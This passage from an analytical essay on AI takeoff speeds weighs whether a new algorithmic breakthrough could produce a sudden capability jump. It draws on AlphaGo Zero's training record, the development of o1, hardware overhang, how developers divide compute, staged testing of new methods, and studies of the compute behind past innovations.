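Another participant points out that engineers may not follow evolution's order. Inventors developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rat brains may also already contain every insight essential to human intelligence. In that case, getting from rats to humans still required evolving extra blood vessels and ways to prevent brain cancer, whereas a researcher could change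 one number and buy more processors.

Byrnes thinks his claim survives the argument from small steps, because half a brain algorithm may be very useful to an animal but unimpressive next to a language model. The first commenter asks why, even so, the gap between a partial algorithm and a complete one should be short. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, a few of them might give researchers an AGI that is ruinously expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and they might need years to find the rest. The genome has room for 20 innovations. Given evolution's record, partial designs probably work, but that record doesn't show whether companies would want them or how quickly researchers would complete them.

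### AlphaGo Zero's passage through the human range

Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself several board games from scratch. Such a program needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to reach strongly superhuman play. Greenblatt checked the comparison against the published training record of AlphaGo Zero.

Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one lost. About 15 hours into training, one version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 2400, roughly the same as the thousandth-best human player. By hour 40 it had reached 4000, somewhat above the best human. It therefore covered the top of the human range in 25 hours, and the total compute it had used by hour 40 was a little less than three times what it had used by hour 15.

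Greenblatt puts this gain at about 1.9 standard deviations, or about four per tenfold increase in compute, if there are between 100,000 and a million serious Go players. He thinks this overstates the pace. Performance late in a run often improves because the program is making smaller adjustments, not just because it has had more training. The network was probably also the wrong size for the shorter run. DeepMind's final version had a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. Greenblatt's overall estimate is two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

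He defines a skilled player as two standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play as 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations. The table shows how much extra compute closing this gap requires at different rates. He expects the third rate, 1.2, for general AI systems that already match top humans.

| Standard deviations per 10× compute | Extra compute needed | Months of progress at g = 15 |
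|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24× | 14 |
| 2 | 560× | 28 |
| 1.2 | 38,000× | 47 |

Greenblatt's rounded figure for Go is 30 to 300 times, which equals 15 to 25 months of progress. A developer with enough spare hardware could make that progress much sooner. In 25 hours, AlphaGo Zero made only about a third of it, gaining 1.9 of the 5.5 standard deviations.

Byrnes is right that once the method worked, AlphaGo Zero needed only more training, and no new idea, to pass the best humans. But the 25 hours come from one run of a mature method. Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and earlier ones did quite well with human heuristics and by imitating human games. The original AlphaGo also began by imitating human play, and Greenblatt suspects that it moved through the human range much more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. Christiano thinks AlphaGo still put the field a few years ahead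 of its trend, because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer had been setting the pace.

Go is also unusually well suited to fast learning, because a program can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner. Running a company or designing an experiment gives slower and less certain feedback. A method that learned these tasks as quickly as AlphaGo Zero learned Go would confirm much of what Byrnes expects, but AlphaGo Zero's success does not show that such a method exists.

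### From a 2023 prototype to o1 and its successors

Reasoning models are a more recent example, and closer to how companies now develop AI. Greenblatt calls them arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their period and considers their development very continuous. He notes that OpenAI had some prototype in November 2023. It released a preview of o1 about ten months later, in September 2024, and the full version that December. o1's successor, o3, followed in April 2025.

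When OpenAI released o1, outsiders saw a gain worth about ten months of progress, but people inside the company had been working with earlier versions for most of a year. Christiano says more generally that many technologies that seem to appear suddenly come from private projects that stayed quiet until they had something to show. The releases after o1 made further large gains in competitive programming and mathematics, so the first public version was far from the method's limit.

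This history fits the argument that first versions are weak, but OpenAI has not published how capable the 2023 prototype was, so the ten months show only that development took time. Yudkowsky also warns that people can find a precursor for almost anything once they know what to look for. The steady gains after o1, which anyone could measure, are therefore stronger evidence than the existence of a prototype.

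Reasoning models are also language models with additional training, so their developers could build on everything that already worked. Gradual improvement is most likely under those conditions. Byrnes's prediction is about a method that would start with none of those advantages, so the history of o1 is weak evidence for or against it.

### Greenblatt's rough probabilities

Greenblatt argues for gradual progress, but he thinks there is about a 10 per cent chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, taking place over about a month, leads to very powerful AI from well below that level. He gives about 40 per cent to a different possibility, in which very powerful AI emerges after a shift in methods less than a year old has sped up progress substantially, perhaps only briefly. He is quite uncertain about the second figure.

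Greenblatt gives a 10 per cent chance to something close to a capability jump and a 40 per cent chance to a temporary rise in the growth rate. In the second case, developers would still pass through the intermediate levels, but might take only months. Greenblatt does not say whether the two possibilities overlap. If they don't, his estimates imply about a 50 per cent chance that a recent breakthrough will play a major part in the arrival of very powerful AI.

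Both numbers are Greenblatt's judgement. He did not calculate them from a record of past breakthroughs or a model of AI development, so they are not evidence of how often such breakthroughs happen. They also can't be compared directly with the one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes to Christiano, because his test concerned the growth of world output. They do show how much the argument from weak first versions affects the estimates of someone who finds it persuasive. Greenblatt considers a month-long breakthrough unlikely, but a one-in-ten chance is large enough for a developer or government to prepare for.

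## Whether there is spare hardware to exploit a new method

A research group that makes a breakthrough still needs chips to train and run a large system with it. It can use idle chips without interrupting other work. Even if every chip in the industry is in use, the group doesn't necessarily have to wait for new ones, because owners can reassign the chips they have. To do so, they have to stop some of their current work, which may be a few experiments or a service that brings in a large part of the company's revenue. Chips whose design suits the new method badly are little help even if they are idle.

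### The overhang argument

A hardware overhang is existing computing hardware that a new method could immediately use far more effectively than present methods do. People who expect an overhang argue that chip makers build more and better chips every year, whether or not researchers have good ideas for using them. If methods fall behind, unused potential builds up. A group with the right idea could then go from a trial on a hundred chips to a run on a hundred thousand without waiting for a new factory. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines the first working artificial mind being enlarged a hundredfold with extra processors.

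One version of the argument is that if larger brains explain the gap between humans and other apes, extra hardware might make an AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to gain ability, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. They would have left it unused only if the opportunity had appeared suddenly, for example because of a new algorithm. On this view, spare hardware can enlarge a jump only if a new idea has already started it.

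It is less obvious whether building more data centres uses up the overhang or adds to it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an online essay, treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, computing per dollar and software efficiency. Any mixture of the three can produce a given level of capability, so if developers get there mainly by spending more, more software improvements remain for later. In this model, using up the room for extra spending three times as fast more than doubles the top speed of progress after AI has taken over most intellectual work. The essay presents its numbers as illustrative, and several of its parameters are arbitrary.

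A reply to the essay objects that the room for extra spending can change. There is more room when the largest training run uses a smaller share of the world's AI chips, and the stock of chips keeps growing. Answering the question therefore depends partly on measuring that share.

### How developers divide their chips

The most detailed public breakdown of spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started with press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated actual research spending at $2 billion. It then combined research and training into $5 billion for research and development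 (R&D), because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

Next, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it used the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip per hour). The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into chip-hours, often with very wide ranges. For example, it put the training that turned GPT-4o into reasoning models such as o1 at 1 to 30 per cent of the original run.

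The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, the total is consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large reported losses.

Final runs also take a small share of R&D compute spending at other developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and found shares of 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The rest pays for experiments at various sizes, for generating training data, and for models that the companies never release. Final runs probably account for a larger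 share of computing operations than of spending, because chips that run experiments stand idle more often during failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was due to reach about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million that year. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total. Anthropic, by contrast, shifted towards research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The table compares the two companies, in billions of dollars.

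| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6.8 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Training, research and internal use | 5.0 (74%) | at least 1.2 (52%) | at least 5.9 (66%) |
| Serving users, paying and free | 1.8 (26%) | at most 1.1 | at most 3.0 |

The research share could also grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will eventually give 35 per cent of its compute to experiments and another 20 per cent to generating training data.

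### What a frontier-sized run would displace

Suppose a developer has a million chips. Half serve users, 100,000 are training a frontier model, and 400,000 run experiments and generate data. Its researchers find a promising new method and want 300,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $1.3 billion of computing.

The developer could stop the current frontier run and half of its other research. It would then delay its next product and, for three months, learn much less about how to improve its existing models. Or it could take the chips from users and lose 60 per cent of its capacity to serve them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent. At that ratio, a developer that cut $1.3 billion of computing for customers would lose almost $9 billion of revenue.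 This is an average, and a sensible company would lose less by cutting free or low-value use first, but taking the chips from research would still cost much less.

The run would be expensive but affordable, at less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

### Why full use does not prevent a jump

The example assumes that the new method needs extra chips, but an efficient method may not need any. Suppose the developer has already assigned 100,000 chips to its next frontier run when its researchers find a method with a tenfold gain. The developer uses the new method on those chips and gets a result that would have taken a million chips with the old one. It needs no idle chips and takes none from other projects. The table shows how far this puts the developer ahead of the trend at 15-fold annual growth, and how much the number of chips affects that lead.

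| Chips in the run | Effective compute, compared with the original plan | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5× | 7 |
| 100,000 (as planned) | 10× | 10 |
| 200,000 | 20× | 13 |
| 500,000 | 50× | 17 |

The new method alone provides ten months of progress, and using five times as many chips adds another seven. With half the planned chips, the developer would still get most of the jump. If another run is already using the chips, the developer may let it finish, which could take a few months. This would delay the jump without shrinking it, because the new method will still be ten times as efficient when the next run starts.

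A developer could also gain only a limited amount by moving all its chips to one run. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2024, the company had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s by mid-year, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. The run would then have used between a fifth and a half of those chips. OpenAI could have made the run two to five times larger by stopping everything else, which would have been worth three to seven months of progress.

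The chips outside any one company are a bigger reserve. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory together had about 15 per cent. These shares and Epoch AI's chip counts imply a world total of around 17 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI had a tenth. A developer with OpenAI's share would gain another factor of ten, or ten months, by taking over every AI chip on Earth, which no company could do quickly, if at all.

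These limits are compatible with the overhang argument, in which a method goes from a hundred chips to a hundred thousand. That thousandfold increase is measured from the new method's first trial, not from the best existing system. If the method makes compute ten times as effective, a trial on a hundred chips has a hundredth of the effective compute of a frontier run that uses older methods on a hundred thousand. When the new method also runs on a hundred thousand chips, it has ten times the effective compute of that frontier run. Its developers see an enormous improvement, but the best system's effective compute rises only tenfold. The jump would be larger only if the method's gain increased with scale.

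A chip shortage is also most able to hold back this kind of method. Suppose a new design has the Transformer's advantage in slope over the LSTM but is only half as efficient as the current method at the planned budget. The two methods would perform equally well only in a run about six times larger. OpenAI could not have managed a run that size in mid-2024 even by stopping everything else, and at fivefold annual growth the hardware would take 13 months to arrive. In that case, the new method would catch up gradually as budgets grew.

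Hardware does not limit every training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although its R&D budget had grown. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure, since a larger one would have taken longer. A company in that position could use a larger run for a new method if it were willing to wait.

#### The evidence that managers demand

When all of a company's chips are in use, every large run means cancelling other work. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it can supply. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says products such as image generation forced the company to make difficult trade-offs. A new method therefore has to look better than the work it would displace, and its advocates may have to show good results at a moderate size before they get the chips for a frontier run.

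Researchers may not get the compute they expect even after a public promise. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less, and that its compute came from a general budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The team was doing safety research with no product to sell, so a method that promised a better model would presumably compete more successfully for compute.

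Managers' beliefs about the future also affect whether a new method gets hardware. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview about OpenAI dropping video generation to concentrate on its core language models, Brockman said that text models would lead to AGI. A manager who believes that has little reason to take hardware from them for a rival approach. This may be the main way that full use of hardware slows a radically new idea, because its early results would be the easiest to dismiss.

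### How quickly chips can change jobs

Chips that a developer already controls can switch between running models and training them within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that Anthropic uses a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, most of which serve users. When demand falls in the evening, Anthropic uses some of the chips for training runs, which it pauses the next day. A developer could immediately use those hours for a new method that runs on the same chips, though the pauses would make a large run take longer.

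Larger transfers are also possible at short notice. In March 2025, users flooded OpenAI's image generator with requests for pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio. The company decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", as Brockman recalled in a video quoted in The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025). Exploiting a new method would require a transfer in the opposite direction. The episode shows that large transfers are feasible, but also that research is the first to lose compute when demand rises.

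A developer with suitable chips and working software could probably assemble a large training run in weeks. It could take much longer if the chips are in the wrong place, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results and need fast connections. A company can't turn thousands of small groups of chips in scattered data centres into one efficient cluster.

#### Contracts and suppliers

Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity and can't walk away from most of it, but the contracts mainly restrict what it pays. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft some $250 billion "regardless of actual usage". The company describes its compute as a single resource that all its workloads share. These commitments don't tie chips to the old method, and they make leaving chips idle more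 wasteful.

Contracts matter more when a developer needs chips it doesn't yet have. Anthropic attributes its present capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, and some of its current orders will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. It can rent chips sooner at a higher price. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity from SpaceX, with full delivery expected in December. Even a large transfer between companies can therefore take months instead of years. A developer that needs chips quickly would also depend on competitors. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and compete with it directly (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026), and Anthropic warns investors that conflicts of interest could reduce its access to compute.

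An AI developer can reassign chips from serving customers to exploiting a new method, but keeping those customers is harder. A company that has built its products on a model will not accept three months of poor service, and it can switch to a competitor.

#### Chips that suit some methods better than others

Modern AI chips are fastest when they perform the same simple operation on large blocks of numbers, which suits transformers well. A method that relied on many small, irregular steps would leave much of each chip idle, so a theoretical tenfold gain could disappear in practice.

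A chip's flexibility also depends on its software. Nvidia has improved its programming system, CUDA, since 2006, and researchers can use it to run nearly any machine-learning algorithm on Nvidia's processors. Amazon's Trainium relies on a newer compiler (the program that turns an algorithm into instructions for the chip). Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that Amazon's chip designers lent Anthropic one of the first Trainium chips for a weekend, and an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the compiler during that time. An unfamiliar method would probably expose more such flaws than a Transformer does.

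Nvidia chips account for about a third of the value of Anthropic's named contracts, and most of the rest is for chips designed by Google and Amazon. If a new method ran well only on Nvidia hardware, Anthropic would have to adapt it before using the rest. It has some practice at this, since its own coordination software already distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. But making a new method run fast on any chip is harder than moving a familiar workload between chips.

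### Hardware for a successor to language models

The strongest argument for an overhang is that a very different method could replace language models and use their data centres. Greenblatt, who expects gradual progress, accepts part of this. He thinks an early version of the new method would be inefficient, so its progress would depend partly on how fast its developers could get more computing power. That could be quite fast if the language models' data centres were still available. Once developers had used those, they would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, which could be much slower.

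A large stock of hardware could also make progress more gradual, because it would let someone use a crude version of the method years earlier. If only small computers existed, nobody could use the method seriously until researchers had made it much more efficient, and the first useful system might appear just as further improvements were coming quickly.

Byrnes expects hardware to matter even less, because he thinks people will eventually train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. If the first version were a thousand times less efficient than that, it would need a thousand cards, which would be less than 0.06 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 even if each card were as powerful as an H100. It would have to be about a million times less efficient to occupy more than half of that capacity. If Byrnes is right about the compute, no developer would need to cancel a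 product or persuade a sceptical manager to free up hardware, and the third premise needs almost no further argument.

On his view, the spare hardware would instead be used to run copies of a trained system. If each copy also needed only one card, a company with OpenAI's capacity could run more than a million copies as soon as it had one that worked.

### Many copies at once

"Deployment scaling" is AI Impacts' name for the argument that mass copying could cause a jump. A related argument, "train vs. test", is about where the hardware would come from. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, train a system with that design, and run the trained system. If searching takes far more computing power than training, and training far more than running, a developer that finds a good design must already have enough hardware to train the system many times and run vast numbers of copies.

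OpenAI's 2024 spending roughly fits this pattern, with about nine dollars going to experiments and other R&D for each dollar spent on final training runs. The gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run one copy of it is much larger. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing one, so if a cluster trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, it could afterwards process up to 600 billion tokens a day. If each copy processes a million tokens in a full day's work, the cluster could run 600,000 copies. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real number might be several times smaller, but the developer would still have a very large workforce on the day training ended.

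AI Impacts replies to both arguments that the new copies replace software that was nearly as good, as in its audio player example. It accepts that human-level software, if someone developed it immediately, might spread quickly to a lot of hardware, but such software would already be a jump by other measures.

This is right about how copying works, and the figures on compute support it. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 already went to running models for around a billion users. A new model runs on the chips its predecessor used, so if it needs more computing per answer, there will be fewer copies than before.

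The weak point is the assumption that slightly worse software does slightly less work. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent of such jobs, so a person has to check everything. At 99.8 per cent it completes 90 per cent, and for many purposes nobody needs to check. The number of useful copies is then limited only by the number of chips, rather than by how many people can supervise them. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore sharply increase the amount of work AI does on existing hardware. AI Impacts could answer that jobs differ in length and in how much harm a mistake does, so systems would become reliable enough to work unchecked at different times for different jobs. That should spread the rise out, unless a system improves so much at once that it becomes reliable enough for most jobs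 at the same time.

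## Testing an idea at increasing scale before a frontier run

Even developers with enough chips for a frontier run test a new method in small experiments first and then in larger ones, because a failed run can waste hundreds of millions of dollars and several months. This testing delays every new method. Whether it also makes progress more gradual depends on how well the method already performs in the intermediate tests and on how many other improvements the developer saves for the same run.

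### From a first trial to a released model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing the process. Researchers look at many ideas, keep those that work at small scale, test those at medium scale, and try the survivors in larger experiments. They finish by "adding a whole bunch of new and interesting things to the final model recipe".

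Researchers first train one small model with the new method and another without it. If the method looks promising, they tune both versions, searching for the learning rate and other settings that suit each one best. They then train both versions at several sizes, fit a curve to each set of results, and extend the curves to predict the gap at the frontier. A medium run, with a hundredth to a tenth of the frontier run's compute, tests both the prediction and the engineering. OpenAI did "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5, according to *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the people who trained the model. After the frontier run comes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

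A frontier run can still go wrong after all this testing. In the same discussion, quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, one of the developers said they were very unlikely to start a run without bugs. Several apparently unrelated problems in the GPT-4.5 run came from a single fault in how PyTorch, a widely used programming library, added up numbers. About half of the things that looked bad during the run turned out to be harmless.

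### How small experiments mislead

The most common mistake is to compare a well-tuned new method with a badly tuned old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many of those papers used a baseline AdamW recipe that could be made up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate. When they carefully tuned every optimiser, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

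That advantage also shrank as the models grew. The best alternatives were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on models with about 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Gains that grow as computing power grows* describes the opposite case, in which a small trial underestimates a method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, gives some reasons why results change with size. For example, the amount of random noise in the training signal can differ in larger models, and spreading a model over many machines changes the burden of an optimiser's extra memory use and communication.

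Both problems appear in *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026). Xin tested a change to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, on models with 2 to 15 million active parameters. When the old and new versions used the same settings, the new one seemed to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52 on the smallest model. After Xin tuned both, the factor was 1.03. But the advantage that remained after tuning grew by about 40 per cent between the smallest and largest models.

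The best settings also changed with model size. When Xin used the two smaller models to predict the best settings for the largest, the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. For the new version, using the predicted settings caused a loss about 40 per cent as large as the real difference between the two versions at that size. Xin tested the larger sizes with only one run per setting, and all the models were tiny. Even so, the experiment shows why developers can't simply copy settings from a small model when they are looking for a small gain.

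Stopping a test run early can also lead researchers to choose the wrong optimiser. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers could change several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run. Hardware can matter too. A study published at about the same time ranked the optimisers differently, and Wen and colleagues think this is largely because it trained its small models on fewer examples at a time, which suited its smaller set of chips.

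A 1.1-fold efficiency gain may still be worth having, because it would save about $35 million on a run like GPT-4.5, which cost roughly $390 million based on Epoch AI's figures. But in a small, badly tuned experiment, researchers can't distinguish such a gain from a twofold gain or from no gain. A tenfold gain is much harder to misjudge, so the ideas that could cause a jump need the least careful testing.

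### A timetable for one idea

How long this takes depends on the size of the runs and the number of chips. Suppose an H100 can carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed but averages 40 per cent of that in practice, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Suppose also that the frontier run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses 100,000 chips. The last column is a guess that includes time to prepare each stage and study the results.

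| Stage | Runs | Chips | Days of computing | Weeks in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 50 of 10²⁰ operations | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Tuning old and new methods | 100 of 10²¹ | 500 | 6 | 4 |
| Fitting curves | 2 each of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ | 500 | 13 | 6 |
| Medium run | 1 of 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 29 | 6 |
| Frontier run | 1 of 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 87 | 13 |
| Post-training and safety tests | varies | varies | varies | 10 |

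Done one after another, these stages take 43 weeks, or about ten months, but some can overlap. Researchers can save four weeks by tuning the methods while the first runs for the curves are under way. They can also work out the post-training on the model from the medium run, which shortens the last stage from ten weeks to perhaps four. The total is then 33 weeks, or about seven and a half months.

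The medium run and the frontier run can overlap only if the developer accepts the risk. If it skips the medium run, the total falls to 27 weeks. Even a developer that believed in the idea from the start and skipped every test would need about four months. If an idea just misses the start of one frontier run, the developer may also have to wait months for the next.

GPT-4.5 took longer. According to Deciphr AI, its developers said they began the project about two years before the discussion and worked on it for about a year before training started. That time went into a whole new model on a new cluster, rather than a single idea. The model designers and computer system designers worked closely together for the last six to nine months before the run. OpenAI had to connect several clusters because no single one was large enough, so part of the delay came from the hardware and would have occurred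 even without new algorithms.

Compute is a small part of the cost of the early stages. In the example, everything before the medium run uses about a thousandth of the frontier run's compute, and the medium run uses a thirtieth. The early stages are expensive because a developer has to test many ideas that fail for each one that works.

#### When testing makes a jump smaller

The delay from testing does not by itself make a jump smaller. Other new methods go through similar tests, so the past trend already includes testing time. A tenfold gain that arrives seven months after its discovery still puts the best system ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

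Testing spreads out a gain only if the test models are better than the existing frontier model. With a tenfold gain, the medium run in the example produces a model equal to one trained by the old method with 10²⁶ operations, a third of what the existing frontier model used. The best available system therefore doesn't improve until the frontier run finishes, and the whole gain arrives at once.

With a thousandfold gain, the medium run would already have 33 times the old frontier's effective compute, about 15 months of progress at g = 15. The frontier run would add another 15 months of progress about three months later. Staging would split one enormous jump into two very large ones. Developers would know to expect them, because an earlier run of only 10²³ operations would have produced a model with a third of the old frontier's effective compute. But they might skip the remaining tests in the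 hope of beating their competitors.

### What it took to develop 36 innovations

Researchers have developed many useful methods with little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. They range from the Transformer to ways of dividing a model among thousands of chips. Meta and DeepSeek described their training in unusual detail, so Barnett could choose methods that developers had adopted rather than ones that other researchers often cite.

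For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those in side experiments, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some of the figures came from the researchers. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they produce mathematically identical results faster or more conveniently. Developers can check such a method in a few steps, but they may need thousands of chips to do it.

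Among the remaining innovations, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed roughly doubled each year, but computing power per dollar rose by only about 30 per cent a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. The innovation that used the most compute, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ operations, nearly 10,000 times as many as the Transformer.

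Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on computing. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and limits at that level might have more effect.

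The compute needed to develop a typical innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, but the compute used in frontier runs has grown faster. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the share of a run's compute needed to develop a typical innovation halves every year. On these figures, the fourth premise, that a new method needs little testing at large scale, is becoming easier to satisfy.

But the figures leave out a lot of testing. Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced a method, so failed attempts and later trials at larger scale are mostly missing. His entry for the 2022 correction to training budgets is about 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, so it can't include the full-scale test that convinced other developers. Barnett also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers tend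 to cite their own work. On the other hand, researchers with less computing power would probably have designed experiments that needed less of it, so the amounts Barnett counted are probably above the minimum needed.

### Methods that seem to need scale

Josephson's group drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own survey and experiments. It calls an advance "compute-independent" if its benefit doesn't depend on scale, and "compute-dependent" if it helps little, or even hurts, until a model is large. In his guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the efficiency gained over the years. If it takes large experiments to show that these advances work, testing would slow down the most important ideas.

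The post describes experiments on one model with about 165 million parameters, but the paper by Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues gives results for two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million. The group trained each model for 50,000 steps with one method added at a time, and counted the steps it needed to match the unmodified model's final error. A model that matched it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a modified model never matched that error, the group counted the steps the unmodified model had needed to reach the modified model's best result, which gives a gain below 1.

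| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| *Expected to help at any scale* | | |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding (represents word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| *Expected to need scale* | | |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
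| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods worked better in larger models, as the group expected, but only enough to stop hurting performance. The experiment is also a strange test of multi-query attention, whose main benefit is making the finished model cheaper to run. In the original 2019 paper, the part of the model that generates text ran about 12 times as fast.

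The combined gain from the methods that were supposed to help equally at any scale also changed, falling by almost half between two models that differ only about twofold in size. Sanderson and colleagues lacked the resources to train larger models, and they stopped after a twelfth of the steps in a full run. Their results also contain an inconsistency. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a lower error than the unmodified one, which by their definition should give a gain above 1, but they report 0.96. The experiments therefore support the distinction only weakly, and most of the evidence for it comes from the survey of earlier work.

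#### The Transformer in both studies

The clearest disagreement with Barnett is over the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues treat it as the leading example of an advance that needs scale, and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times. But they get this estimate from the translation experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations beat the best earlier system for English to German, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. For English to French, a larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations matched a group of models that had used 1.2 × 10²¹.

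So the gain was already obvious in small experiments. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day under the timetable's assumptions. This was not a large amount of compute even in 2017, since one of the older systems in the comparison had used 30 times as much.

Both studies can be partly right, because Barnett measured the compute it took to introduce a method, while Josephson's group focused on the scale at which its benefits are largest. Mixture-of-experts models fit the group's account better. DeepSeek's version took over 10²³ operations to develop, far above Barnett's strictest limit. Barnett's half also counts every method equally, so a minor change to how a model splits text has the same weight as the Transformer. If the other half contained most of the large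 gains, a compute limit would slow progress more than the count suggests.

The Transformer is still the most important case for anyone worried about a jump, and it passed its first serious test on a very small budget. The heavy spending came later, as developers learned how large they could make it.

### Saving improvements for one large run

Staging can also make progress less even. A developer starts a frontier run only occasionally and usually fixes most of the recipe in advance. Improvements that researchers find in the meantime have to wait for the next run and enter it together.

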